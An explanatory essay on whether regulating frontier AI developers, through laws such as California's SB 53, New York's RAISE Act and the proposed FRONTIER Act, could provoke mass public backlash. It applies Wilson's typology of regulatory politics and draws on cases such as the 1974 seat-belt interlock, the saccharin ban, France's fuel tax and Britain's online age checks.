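# Would regulating frontier AI impose the everyday costs that cause mass backlash?

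## What are the rules on frontier AI, and what would count as a mass backlash?

Frontier AI regulation means laws that place duties on the companies training the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California has had such a law since January 2026. When one of these companies releases a new model, it must publish a report on its website describing what the model is for and what the company found when it looked for catastrophic risks. A fuel tax, by contrast, falls directly on drivers, who pay it at the pump every week, see the price on roadside signs, and have a fair idea which government to blame. Whether rules on AI companies could provoke similar anger depends partly on who ends up paying for them, which the political scientist James Q. Wilson thought was the first thing to ask about any policy. It also depends on how strict the rules are, since AI regulation can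 mean anything from a duty to publish a report to a ban on training new models.

### Whom the rules bind

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Legislators usually use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns, as a stand-in for capability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations and count later fine-tuning towards the total. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* explains that a developer above this threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue counts as "large" and has heavier duties. A start-up that sells an app built on someone else's model has not trained a model of that size, so it has no duties under either law.

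Frontier rules are legal duties on these developers. They don't include the much larger field of rules on uses, which bind the banks, hospitals and employers that deploy AI systems. Frontier rules cover far fewer companies. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten.

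Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on uses of AI, which target particular harms, can be considerably more burdensome than rules on the technology itself, because they cover far more activity by far more people. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until March 2025 and whose framework appeared in at least a dozen states. Businesses using AI would have had to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for any system making decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to jobs, loans, insurance and the like. The bill defined a decision so loosely that it included the small choices leading up to the final one. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed the paperwork, because the site's algorithm "decides" who sees the advertisement.

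Ball and Ramakrishnan make the employer in that story a small business, which is a little unfair to the bill, because by their own description it exempted corporate users that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. The burden would have fallen on mid-sized and large firms. There are still a great many of these, with many employees and customers, and none of the firms train AI models. Bills like this one are probably the first concern for anyone worried that AI law will burden ordinary people.

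The scope of frontier rules can change over time, though. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies each year, including some that are nowhere near the frontier. It can also miss models that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding while almost certainly falling below 10^26. They would rather identify developers by spending, and suggest $1 billion a year on AI research and development as an illustration. Covering too many companies is the more important problem for the politics of cost, because a law aimed at a handful of giants could end up binding ordinary software firms if lawmakers don't update the threshold.

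### Five levels of strictness

The lightest frontier rule is disclosure, which requires developers to tell the public or a regulator what they are doing about risk. An outside audit adds an independent check. Under both, the company still decides what to release and when. With a power to block releases, officials can stop a particular model they judge too dangerous from being released. An enforced slowdown would hold back the whole industry, for instance by capping training compute or requiring a wait between generations of models. A pause would stop the training of more capable models for a fixed time or until some condition is met.

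SB 53 and the RAISE Act are disclosure laws. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk, secures its models and responds when something goes wrong. Both statutes define catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Frontier developers of any size must also publish a transparency report with each new model and report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Gluck notes that neither law explicitly requires specific tests. Companies write their own frameworks, and the law then requires them to follow what they wrote. They can include the transparency reports in the technical documents they already publish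 at launch.

New York also requires large developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement of their ownership and contacts on file, and they share the cost of running the office that keeps the register. The fine for ignoring the filing requirement is $1,000 a day, which is a weak deterrent for companies of this size.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It also regulates uses of AI, and Ball and Ramakrishnan cite it as an example of how onerous such rules can get, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.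 Although people usually describe the Act as a transparency and testing regime, it also lets the European Commission order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released that June. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and frozen state laws on AI development for three years.

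The FRONTIER Act places more duties on larger developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Every developer above 10^26 operations must publish transparency reports. A large developer, with at least $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, must also publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that the company follows it. A very large developer, with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must also retain a licensed verification organisation that can access its unredacted records at any time. That organisation judges whether the company has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

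The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, its release or its use inside the company. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. If the company asks for a hearing, the Secretary has the burden of justifying the order. Each order applies to one model, but that could be a model people already use, and losing a familiar product feels different from never getting a new one. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), tells officials to review its thresholds at least every two years and lets them raise the thresholds by regulation, but gives them no matching power to lower them.

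Two Senate proposals could also block a model's release. A bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. As introduced in September 2025, it would bar a company from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the company took part and handed over what the government asked for. A separate group led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar has been negotiating a "duty of care", which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government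 could block a model it judged unsafe and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, though the senators had published no text and were still arguing over how far the power should go.

The penalties and status of the main measures are below. The figures for the two state laws come from Gluck, and those for the FRONTIER Act come from Trahan's office.

| Measure | Strictest level | Companies bound | Penalty | Status, early December 2026 |
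|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Disclosure | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure | The same, for models with a link to New York | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Signed December 2025; due to take effect January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk chapter | Power to block | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
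| FRONTIER Act | Power to block | Above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | In House committees |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Power to block | Above 10^26 operations | At least $1 million a day | Awaiting a vote |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Power to block | Developers of the most advanced models | No published text | Under negotiation |

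None of the federal proposals looks close to passing. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows no action as of September beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were at a standstill by the end of September, with any committee vote left to the weeks after the November election. Any bill that has not passed by the time the new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Members of the new Congress have shown more appetite for strict rules, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that whatever they pass must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

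An enforced slowdown or a pause is even further off, and no measure in the table would impose either. The best-known proposal for a pause is a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, which they did not do. Almost all evidence of how the American public reacts to frontier rules therefore comes from disclosure rules, and any claim about the heavier levels has to rely on comparisons with other industries.

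### What a mass backlash would look like

Mass backlash means opposition to a rule by large numbers of ordinary people, strong enough to threaten the rule or those who passed it. It should have visible signs: people with no stake in the industry march, strike or block roads; legislators who voted for the rule lose their seats after campaigns in which it was an issue; or a government suspends, weakens or repeals the rule under public pressure. Polls are weaker evidence, since a person who tells a pollster that regulation has gone too far may never think about it again.

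Repeal alone is weak evidence of a mass backlash, because rules often disappear without the public noticing. The FRONTIER Act would override state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office names SB 53 and the RAISE Act among its targets. Both laws could lose most of their force without any voter complaining. SB 1047, an earlier California bill, would have required safety plans and reasonable care from frontier developers. The governor vetoed it in September 2024 after successful lobbying by AI companies and investors, without mass public opposition. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson saying that Congress should "not smother American innovation" and President Trump dismissing fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. Both men can stop a bill, but their statements aren't evidence that voters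 are angry about one.

Complaints from small groups of users would not count as a mass backlash either. If an order took a popular model offline, some subscribers would be furious, and programmers who had built products on it would have a real grievance, but it would take far more than that to frighten a legislator with no AI company in the district. Whether such a legislator would be frightened is a rough but useful test. It also helps classify a company's campaign urging its users to write to Congress, which starts as lobbying and becomes a mass backlash only if large numbers of those users care enough to protest or change their votes.

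A backlash against frontier rules also has to come from people who want less regulation. Tech Times wrote of a "revolt" against the Great American AI Act, but the objection was to its freeze on state consumer protections, and a safety group complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. These critics wanted more regulation, so they don't count as a backlash against frontier rules. Neither do people who are angry about AI itself, because their anger gives politicians a reason to make the rules stricter.

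## What does Wilson's typology predict about who will resist a rule?

Most people who lose money from a rule do nothing about it. A company that expects to lose $100 million will hire lobbyists, but if the same loss is spread over two million customers at $50 each, most of them will never find out. James Q. Wilson built a theory of regulation around this difference, first in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* (1973) and then in the closing chapter of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), a collection of studies of nine American regulatory programmes. DeLong (1982) noted in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the 1980 book, that Wilson found the usual story, in which industries capture their regulators, much too simple. Wilson offered no single explanation in its place, because he thought that different distributions of costs and benefits lead to different kinds of politics.

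### Why small groups organise and large groups don't

The underlying reasoning comes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that people in a large group usually won't act together to pursue a shared interest, even if every member is rational and would gain from success. One of his examples was inflation. Everyone might be better off if everybody spent a little less, but no one cuts their own spending to hold prices down, because one person's restraint makes no noticeable difference and that person will enjoy stable prices anyway if others cut back. Economists call this the free-rider problem. A customer whom campaigners ask for $50 to fight a rule is in the same position, because the campaign will succeed or fail regardless of the $50.

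Small groups are easier to organise. Suppose a rule will cost five equal firms $100 million each, and a $20 million lobbying campaign would probably defeat it. Any one of the firms would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. Olson thought this explained much of the political strength of business, since most industries contain few firms. In figures he cited for 421 metal-products trade associations, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American companies at the frontier of AI, so frontier developers are about as easy to organise as an industry can be.

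Olson thought an industry has its greatest advantage on narrow questions that nobody else follows, such as a tariff or a tax loophole. On questions that divide the whole country, it faces unions and other large organisations, and business as a whole is too big a group to avoid free riders. Frontier developers should therefore do better while AI regulation remains a technical subject than after it becomes a national argument.

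Large groups are also quiet because their members don't know what is happening. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, Peltzman (1976) summarised the economist George Stigler's argument that voters have to spend time finding out how a policy affects them and which politicians support it, which isn't worth doing over a loss of a few dollars. Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, adds that this makes it harder for voters to punish politicians who back policies that hurt them.

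Voting is a partial exception. A large group that can't sustain a lobby can still vote out a legislator, so a mass backlash can take place at the ballot box. Olson accepted that voting takes so little effort that many people do it without asking whether one vote will count. He quoted Samuel Johnson's remark that the English of the eighteenth century would not have given twenty shillings to bring back the exiled Stuart kings, but would have voted for them by twenty to one.

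Peltzman put this threat into a formal model. A politician takes wealth from one group of voters, gives it to another, and tries to maximise the resulting majority, M:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

When a politician transfers more money from one group of voters to another, the gainers become more likely to support the politician, but the losers also become more likely to oppose the politician, since people who lose more are more likely to notice and object. The politician stops when transferring another dollar would lose as much support as it gains, which happens before the losers have paid the most that could be extracted from them. Even a politician devoted to a single industry will therefore hold back somewhat, because the industry's customers could turn against the politician even if they have no lobby.

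### The four kinds of politics

Wilson classified policies by whether the people affected see the costs and benefits as spread widely (diffuse) or falling on a few (concentrated). Costs and benefits can each be either, so there are four combinations. *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) lists general taxes and rising crime among Wilson's examples of diffuse costs, and a fee on one industry and a highway that destroys a particular neighbourhood among his examples of concentrated costs.

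When a few people benefit and everyone pays, the result is client politics. Cameron's textbook chapter on interest groups, *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938 to control fares and entry in the American airline industry. Until the late 1970s the board kept new airlines out and opposed lower fares. Passengers, unlike the airlines, were not organised. Wilson expected the beneficiaries of such policies to avoid attention so that the people paying would not be provoked into organising. If the policy became controversial, he expected the beneficiaries to talk about safety or fraud.

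Entrepreneurial politics is the reverse: a few firms bear the costs and the public benefits. Congress passed car safety laws in the 1960s over the objections of a well-organised industry. Drivers had no organisation of their own, so they needed a political entrepreneur to take up their cause, and found one in the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. A disaster or scandal helps such a campaign. Scholars interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy* argue that corporate scandals can mobilise people around opinions they already hold but haven't acted on. Wilson expected these fights to be public and moralistic, with a villain if possible and little compromise, because compromise would weaken the moral appeal that attracts support. The firms are the ones who resist, and Cameron thinks that after a shocking event they mainly try to delay, by calling for more study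 and waiting for the public to lose interest.

Workplace safety is a standard case of interest-group politics, in which both costs and benefits are concentrated. Unions want employers to remove hazards, and employers don't want to pay for it. Since both sides are organised, neither wins permanently. They look for allies, go to court and reopen the settlement a few years later. The fight can be noisy, but people outside the two groups have little reason to join.

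In majoritarian politics, nearly everyone pays and expects to benefit. Cameron's example is the creation of Social Security in 1935, when neither the supporters nor the opponents of a public pension were especially well organised. Lobbies matter less here, and public opinion and beliefs about the proper role of government matter more. Wilson developed this part of the theory least. He left it out of a 1974 study of business regulation, and Gustavsson had to supply a prediction himself, comparing such policies to insurance.

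A mass backlash requires a cost that reaches many people, so it's most likely under client or majoritarian politics. Client policies usually avoid a backlash because the people who bear the cost don't notice it. Majoritarian policies are riskier because they can impose obvious costs.

### Costs that voters can trace

Wilson counted costs as people perceive them, so his scheme leaves out real losses that nobody notices. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold went further in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), arguing that voters can punish a legislator for a cost only if they notice it, connect it to something the government did, and see that their own legislator helped to do it. A fuel tax meets these conditions fairly easily. Voters probably wouldn't connect a higher chatbot subscription price to government action, because companies change their prices for many reasons.

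Cameron notes that politicians can influence how traceable their decisions are. One way is to put a duty on companies and let them raise their prices. Relying on this would be risky, though. Melnick, in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, a 1998 essay on environmental law, quotes Arnold's warning that vague opinions can quickly become intense once somebody draws attention to an issue. Arnold's model was Nader, who labelled votes in Congress as for or against consumers instead of trying to organise consumers. Journalists spread the labels, and challengers used them against sitting members. Opponents of a rule could copy this method. For example, a company could make the cost traceable by telling its customers which law had raised their bills and who had voted for it.

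People can also turn against a regulator over something that costs them nothing. According to DeLong's account of Wilson's book, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration got into more trouble for requiring split toilet seats and warning farmers that manure is slippery than for any of its more important actions. Ridicule like this turns people against an agency they would otherwise ignore. One obviously silly order from an AI regulator might anger more people than rules that quietly cost them a few dollars a year.

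### Why strict environmental laws passed

From 1970 onwards, companies often lost fights over environmental law. Congress passed a series of demanding statutes and, as Melnick recounts, forced firms to spend enormous amounts on pollution control. Olson's theory seems to rule out such strict laws. Clean air gives each person a small benefit, while the cost of providing it falls on companies that are already organised, so the companies should win.

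Some economists defend the theory by arguing that the laws secretly served business interests, and in some cases they did. In 1977, eastern producers of high-sulphur coal joined environmentalists to win a requirement for scrubbers. Scrubbers remove sulphur from smoke, so the requirement took away much of the advantage of cleaner western coal. American makers of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came to support the treaty restricting CFCs once they realised they could profit from it. Melnick replies that the coal producers could not have won without the environmentalists, and that Congress later taxed away the CFC makers' windfall. If business had been behind most environmental law, its leaders would have needed far more political skill and influence than they have shown elsewhere.

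Part of Melnick's own explanation is that many people will support a cause without expecting anything for themselves. Members of environmental groups paid dues to save the rainforest or the ozone layer, which kept the groups alive for decades. Around 1990 the National Wildlife Federation had 5.6 million members and supporters. Competition between the parties also helped. In 1970 President Nixon proposed national air quality standards, hoping to outflank Senator Edmund Muskie, the favourite for the Democratic nomination. Muskie responded with a stricter bill that required a 90 per cent cut in emissions from new cars.

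Campaigners also told voters that someone else would pay. Carmakers would deal with smog, and chemical companies would clean up toxic waste. Melnick says winning publicity often involved hiding the cost of pollution controls. Car buyers presumably paid part of it, but the public didn't turn against the laws. In 1990–91 about 60 per cent of Americans thought there was too little environmental regulation and 15 per cent thought there was too much. Even in 1994, when Republicans won control of Congress, fewer than one in five said the laws had gone too far.

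This is decent evidence that rules can be expensive for decades without losing public support, as long as the visible costs fall on companies. The lighter frontier rules distribute their costs similarly, but their benefits are harder to see than a reduction in smog, because nobody can see a catastrophe that a rule has prevented.

### Classifying the five levels

Wilson never wrote about frontier AI, so sorting the five levels of strictness takes some judgement, particularly for the heavier ones.

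| Level | Who mainly pays | Who mainly benefits | Likely politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A few developers | The public | Entrepreneurial |
| Outside audit | A few developers | The public and the auditors | Entrepreneurial, with some interest-group politics |
| Power to block a release | The developer, and users who wanted the model | The public, perhaps rival developers | Entrepreneurial; client if it protects established companies |
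| Enforced slowdown | Developers, suppliers and investors, then users | The public | Between entrepreneurial and majoritarian |
| Pause | Developers and much of the public | The public | Majoritarian |

Disclosure rules are easy to classify. Developers spend staff time and lose some secrecy, and the public gets whatever safety results. For a company with more than $500 million in revenue, the cost of writing a report is tiny per customer, and no customer could trace it to a vote in the California or New York legislature. Any serious resistance should come from companies and investors, as it did with SB 1047.

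Outside audits would add a second group of beneficiaries, the auditors and verification organisations that the FRONTIER Act calls for. They would soon have a reason to defend the law and perhaps to extend it. The politics could then resemble a contest between two industries, but the burden on the public would still be small.

A power to block releases is the lightest level of regulation at which users could lose something they would notice. It also gives officials a reason to be too careful. According to Wilson's book, an official at the Food and Drug Administration thinks of a catastrophe as another thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects, and not as the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved. An official deciding whether to allow a dangerous-looking model would probably think much the same way. The resulting delays would be a diffuse cost, but one that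 is hard to notice, because people rarely miss a product they have never used.

An enforced slowdown would cost developers, chipmakers, data-centre builders and investors much more than a disclosure law would. All of these groups are organised or could easily become so, and they would lobby far harder against a slowdown than against disclosure. Users and households that own shares would also bear some of the cost.

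A pause looks majoritarian. Everybody benefits from it if its supporters are right about the danger, and nearly everybody gives something up if AI is as useful as its developers expect. People could also easily trace that loss to the government, since most would know it had ordered the pause. A pause is therefore the level of regulation for which Wilson's and Arnold's theories together most clearly suggest a risk of mass backlash.

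Someone who sees AI mainly as a threat would instead classify a pause as entrepreneurial, because they would see it as imposing a cost on a few rich companies and benefiting everyone else. The legal scholar Peter Schuck, whom DeLong cites, raised a general version of this problem when he asked what happens in the common situation where nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. Voters would have to rely on what others told them about a pause, with campaigners saying that billionaires would bear the cost and the industry saying that families would.

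Cameron makes a more basic objection to Wilson's scheme. He argues that politics partly determines how costs are distributed, so the distribution can't be treated as the cause of the politics. He instead sorts policies by which side is organised. By that method, even a disclosure law may belong under interest-group politics, because AI safety groups already lobby for such laws. This makes little difference to the chance of a mass backlash, since ordinary users are unorganised on either method.

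Whether a rule counts as a cost or a benefit also depends on what it is compared with. Gustavsson's example was a proposal to cut the Swedish tax rate on one income bracket from 65 to 60 per cent. The lower rate still takes money from a few people compared with having no income tax, but it benefits them at the majority's expense compared with the existing rate. Similarly, the FRONTIER Act would burden developers compared with having no law, but it would also override state laws, and Melnick notes that firms operating in many states may prefer one national rule. A developer might therefore support the bill only because it expects something worse if the bill fails.

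### Could safety rules protect the biggest companies?

Many critics expect frontier rules to turn into client politics, with established companies as the clients. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this case using an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. In R Street's version, the Baptists are AI safety advocates, most of them sincere, and the bootleggers are the leading AI companies.

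A company can profit from regulation if it hurts its competitors more. Melnick takes this logic from the business scholar Robert Leone. When a rule raises costs across an industry, prices rise too, and any firm whose costs have risen by less than the price makes more money. Large firms may be better at dealing with paperwork, so they often gain. R Street thinks competition gives leading AI companies a strong motive to seek such rules. Five or six companies have held the lead in capability at different times, with about ten more close behind, and prices for models of a given quality have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Companies also know much more about their models than officials do, which would help them shape the rules in their favour.

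The revenue thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act spare smaller firms most of the duties, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers would. If anything, a start-up below these thresholds gains a slight advantage over OpenAI. I find no comparable protection in a general licensing system, which would require every developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model.

A challenger close to the leaders would be too large for an exemption and would need approval from an office that its established rivals had dealt with for years. The capture argument is therefore weak against disclosure but more serious against licensing.

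R Street gives no example of an AI company that has won a rule of this kind. The industry's lobbying against SB 1047 also suggests that it doesn't want regulation, although companies may simply want rules they have helped to write. Melnick adds that bootleggers are usually the junior partners. They don't start the campaign, and they can't keep a law in place for long once the Baptists lose their influence. The fact that a company gains from a law doesn't prove that the company was responsible for it.

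Regulatory capture would be a good reason to oppose a licensing law, but it wouldn't make a mass backlash likely. Customers would pay somewhat higher prices to fewer companies, and most would never learn why. Air travellers tolerated a similar arrangement for about forty years.

### How resistance changes as the industry grows

Wilson's categories describe a policy at one moment, whereas Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes what happens while policymakers wait. His model, a verbal argument without equations, assumes that people learn what a new technology does mostly by using it. Policymakers who don't yet know which rules would be best therefore have a reason to let the industry grow and see what harm it causes. But growth also gives the industry political power, so policymakers may no longer be able to impose the best rules by the time they know what those are.

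Callander lists four sources of this power: the number of voters in the industry and its supply chain, public sympathy, money, and whether the industry's voters live in places that matter under the electoral rules. An industry can gain money quickly, as crypto companies showed when they used their enormous valuations to become the largest political contributors in the 2024 American elections. Votes are harder to get. Cameron points out that Apple earned $39.5 billion in 2014 but employed fewer than 100,000 people. AI developers may have the same weakness, unless their customers come to care enough to vote in their favor.

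As AI use and investment grow, a rule could also move from one of Wilson's categories to another. When few people use AI, even a pause mainly burdens a handful of companies. Once most workers rely on AI and pension funds own large stakes in the companies that make it, the same pause would also burden much of the public. Heavier rules should become more majoritarian over time, and riskier for the legislators who vote for them. Disclosure rules would change much less, because writing a report costs a company about the same however many customers it has.

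Delay may not always favour the industry. Public sympathy is on Callander's list, and an industry can lose it by growing. The record so far is mixed. California adopted the lighter SB 53 after the defeat of SB 1047, but the federal proposals of 2026, none of which has passed, include powers to block a model. Wilson also thought that people soon stop arguing about whether most new government powers should exist. If so, a modest law passed early could make later amendments easier, even against a stronger industry.

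Callander suggests two ways for policymakers to keep their freedom to act. They could give an independent agency authority over AI early, which would make it harder for the industry to use its influence in the legislature, although the industry might still capture the agency. They could also keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts with many jobs and a sympathetic public image. Competing companies might then lobby against each other, and policymakers could learn something about the technology from their disagreements.

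## What kinds of regulatory cost have set off mass backlash before?

Voters put up with many costs that they could easily trace to the government. Rules that have provoked a backlash are as varied as a required device that stopped cars from starting, a ban on a sweetener, and a few extra cents on a litre of diesel. The British government has kept its age checks for pornography and is now extending them, although in 2025 they looked as though they might provoke a similar backlash.

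### The seat-belt interlock

American cars of the early 1970s had seat belt reminders, and many drivers had learned to get around them. According to the National Academies' *Buckling Up* (2004), two of the most popular tricks were to leave the belt buckled and tuck it behind the seat, or to knot it so that it couldn't retract. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) responded with the ignition interlock, introduced in 1974-model cars. The engine wouldn't start until the driver and front passenger had buckled up, and an alarm sounded if they unbuckled during the trip.

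The seat-belt interlock cost drivers little money, but every time they turned the key, it denied them the choice not to wear a belt. The Truth About Cars' *1974* (2011) describes "widespread outrage" that reached every member of Congress. Members reportedly received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor fired.

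Congress yielded to the backlash and banned the interlock about a year after the cars went on sale. Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire congressman, wrote a bill to ban it, and the House passed the bill overwhelmingly, as Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974) reported. President Ford signed the ban in late October, and NHTSA deleted the requirement on 29 October 1974. A light and a buzzer that ran for no more than eight seconds replaced the interlock.

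The anger over interlocks also set back regulators' hopes of requiring air bags, which hadn't caused it and which protect people without their having to do anything. The Act that killed the interlock gave Congress 60 days to veto any standard requiring air bags, according to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars*. The Act also let owners disconnect the interlocks they already had. Jalopnik's writer drove several 1974 cars and can't recall a working interlock in any of them.

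### The saccharin ban

In March 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to ban saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after a Canadian study found bladder cancers in rats that had eaten large daily doses. Officials said they had no choice, because the Delaney Amendment of 1958 prohibited any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. *Sack Saccharin—Defend Delaney* (Park, 1977) cites the FDA's estimate that saccharin could cause 1,200 cases of bladder cancer a year.

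Americans were eating five million pounds of saccharin a year and had no substitute. The FDA had banned cyclamate, the main alternative, in 1969, and according to the magazine Resources, most diet foods and soft drinks had relied on saccharin ever since. A ban would have forced dieters and diabetics to go back to sugar or go without sweeteners. The FDA's spokesmen also left people with the impression that they would have to drink 800 bottles of soda a day to be in danger, which made the ban sound as silly as the workplace rules on toilet seats.

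The response was immediate. Time reported that saccharin accounted for two of every three letters and phone calls to some congressional offices in a single week. More than 100 senators and representatives soon backed bills to reverse the decision. In April the FDA offered to allow saccharin as a tablet or powder but not in prepared food and drink. American Heritage recounts that this wasn't enough for Congress. The House voted in October to delay the ban. A health policy specialist interviewed in *Health Officials Respond To Vote on Saccharin Ban* (Glass, 1977) attributed the vote largely to pressure from constituents, though he thought the FDA had probably been right.

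The US Congress' *Saccharin Study and Labeling Act* (1977) then barred the FDA for 18 months from banning saccharin and required warning labels instead. The ban never took effect, and Congress eventually repealed the labels too.

Food and soft-drink companies lobbied hard against the saccharin ban, so the backlash wasn't entirely the public's doing. But the letters were real, and people wrote them before they had lost anything, since saccharin stayed on the shelves throughout. People can rebel against a cost before they experience it if they use the product every day and can easily imagine being without it.

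### The French fuel tax

The French government planned to raise fuel taxes on 1 January 2019, by 6.5 cents a litre on diesel and 2.9 cents on petrol, according to Public Finance Focus' *French government suspends fuel tax*. A driver who filled a 50-litre diesel tank every week would have paid about €170 more a year, on top of a rise in January 2018.

The people who objected most lived in the countryside and on the outer edges of cities, where people drive more, as The Hindu's *France suspends planned fuel tax hike for six months* explains. They had no metro to use instead. From mid-November, protesters in yellow high-visibility vests blocked roads across the country, and some of the protests turned violent. Fortune (2018) reported that they complained the tax would fall hardest on people who already had low wages or no job. Shops, hotels and restaurants told the finance minister that they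 had lost 15 to 50 per cent of their revenue.

After three weeks the prime minister suspended the increase for six months. A day later President Macron dropped it from the 2019 budget altogether, as Mediapart's *In face of continuing protests, Macron finally scraps fuel tax rise* reported.

The fuel tax probably triggered the protests but was not their only cause. The Connexion lists two other demands, a higher minimum wage and the return of the wealth tax, which the government had abolished the year before. Raising taxes on diesel so soon after cutting them for the rich made it easy to argue that the wrong people were paying. The protests also continued for months after the government dropped the fuel tax.

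Swiss voters rejected a comparable cost more quietly, in a referendum in June 2021. Parliament had passed a revision of the country's main climate law that extended carbon pricing and provided for a climate charge on motor fuel to rise from 5 to 12 cents a litre. According to *Key predictors for climate policy support and political mobilization* (2023), 51.6 per cent voted against it. The vote was too close to be much of a revolt, but it stopped the revision.

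### Britain's online age checks

Since 25 July 2025, British law has required online services that allow pornography or certain other harmful material to check that their users are adults. Ticking a box marked "over 18" isn't enough. On the pornography sites the regulator Ofcom studied, about two-thirds of completed checks used software that estimates a person's age from their face. Others used an identity document, an email address or a mobile phone account. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) counted 69 million checks on just 32 services in the second half of 2025.

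The checks cost companies little, typically about 6p each, but they inconvenienced users and reduced their privacy. In Ipsos' *Online Safety Act* (2025), a poll from the first week of August, 61 per cent of Britons expected the Act to lead to personal data being compromised, and 58 per cent expected it to lead to government censorship.

After the UK introduced age checks, daily visits to adult sites fell by about a third, although some of those visitors were still using the sites and were just no longer counted as British. Use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, more than doubled to a peak of over 1.4 million people a day, according to The Independent's *Here’s what happened when porn sites introduced UK age checks*. A petition on the UK Parliament's website, *Repeal the Online Safety Act* (2025), collected 550,137 signatures. The EFF,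 an American digital rights group, called this one of the largest public expressions of concern about a British digital law in recent history.

That may be true, but the petition's signatures came to less than 1 per cent of the population. On 28 July, three days after the checks began, the government replied that it had no plans to repeal the Act. Parliament debated the petition in December and did not change the law.

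Polls suggest that the government had little reason to fear a backlash. Support for the checks was 80 per cent just before they started and 69 per cent a week later, according to YouGov, though the first question mentioned only pornography sites and the second was broader. Eight months on, support had recovered to 75 per cent. By then about a third of Britons had encountered a check, and YouGov found that 63 per cent of them still supported the rule. Men in Generation Z were the only group about evenly split, with 46 per cent in favour and 43 per cent against.

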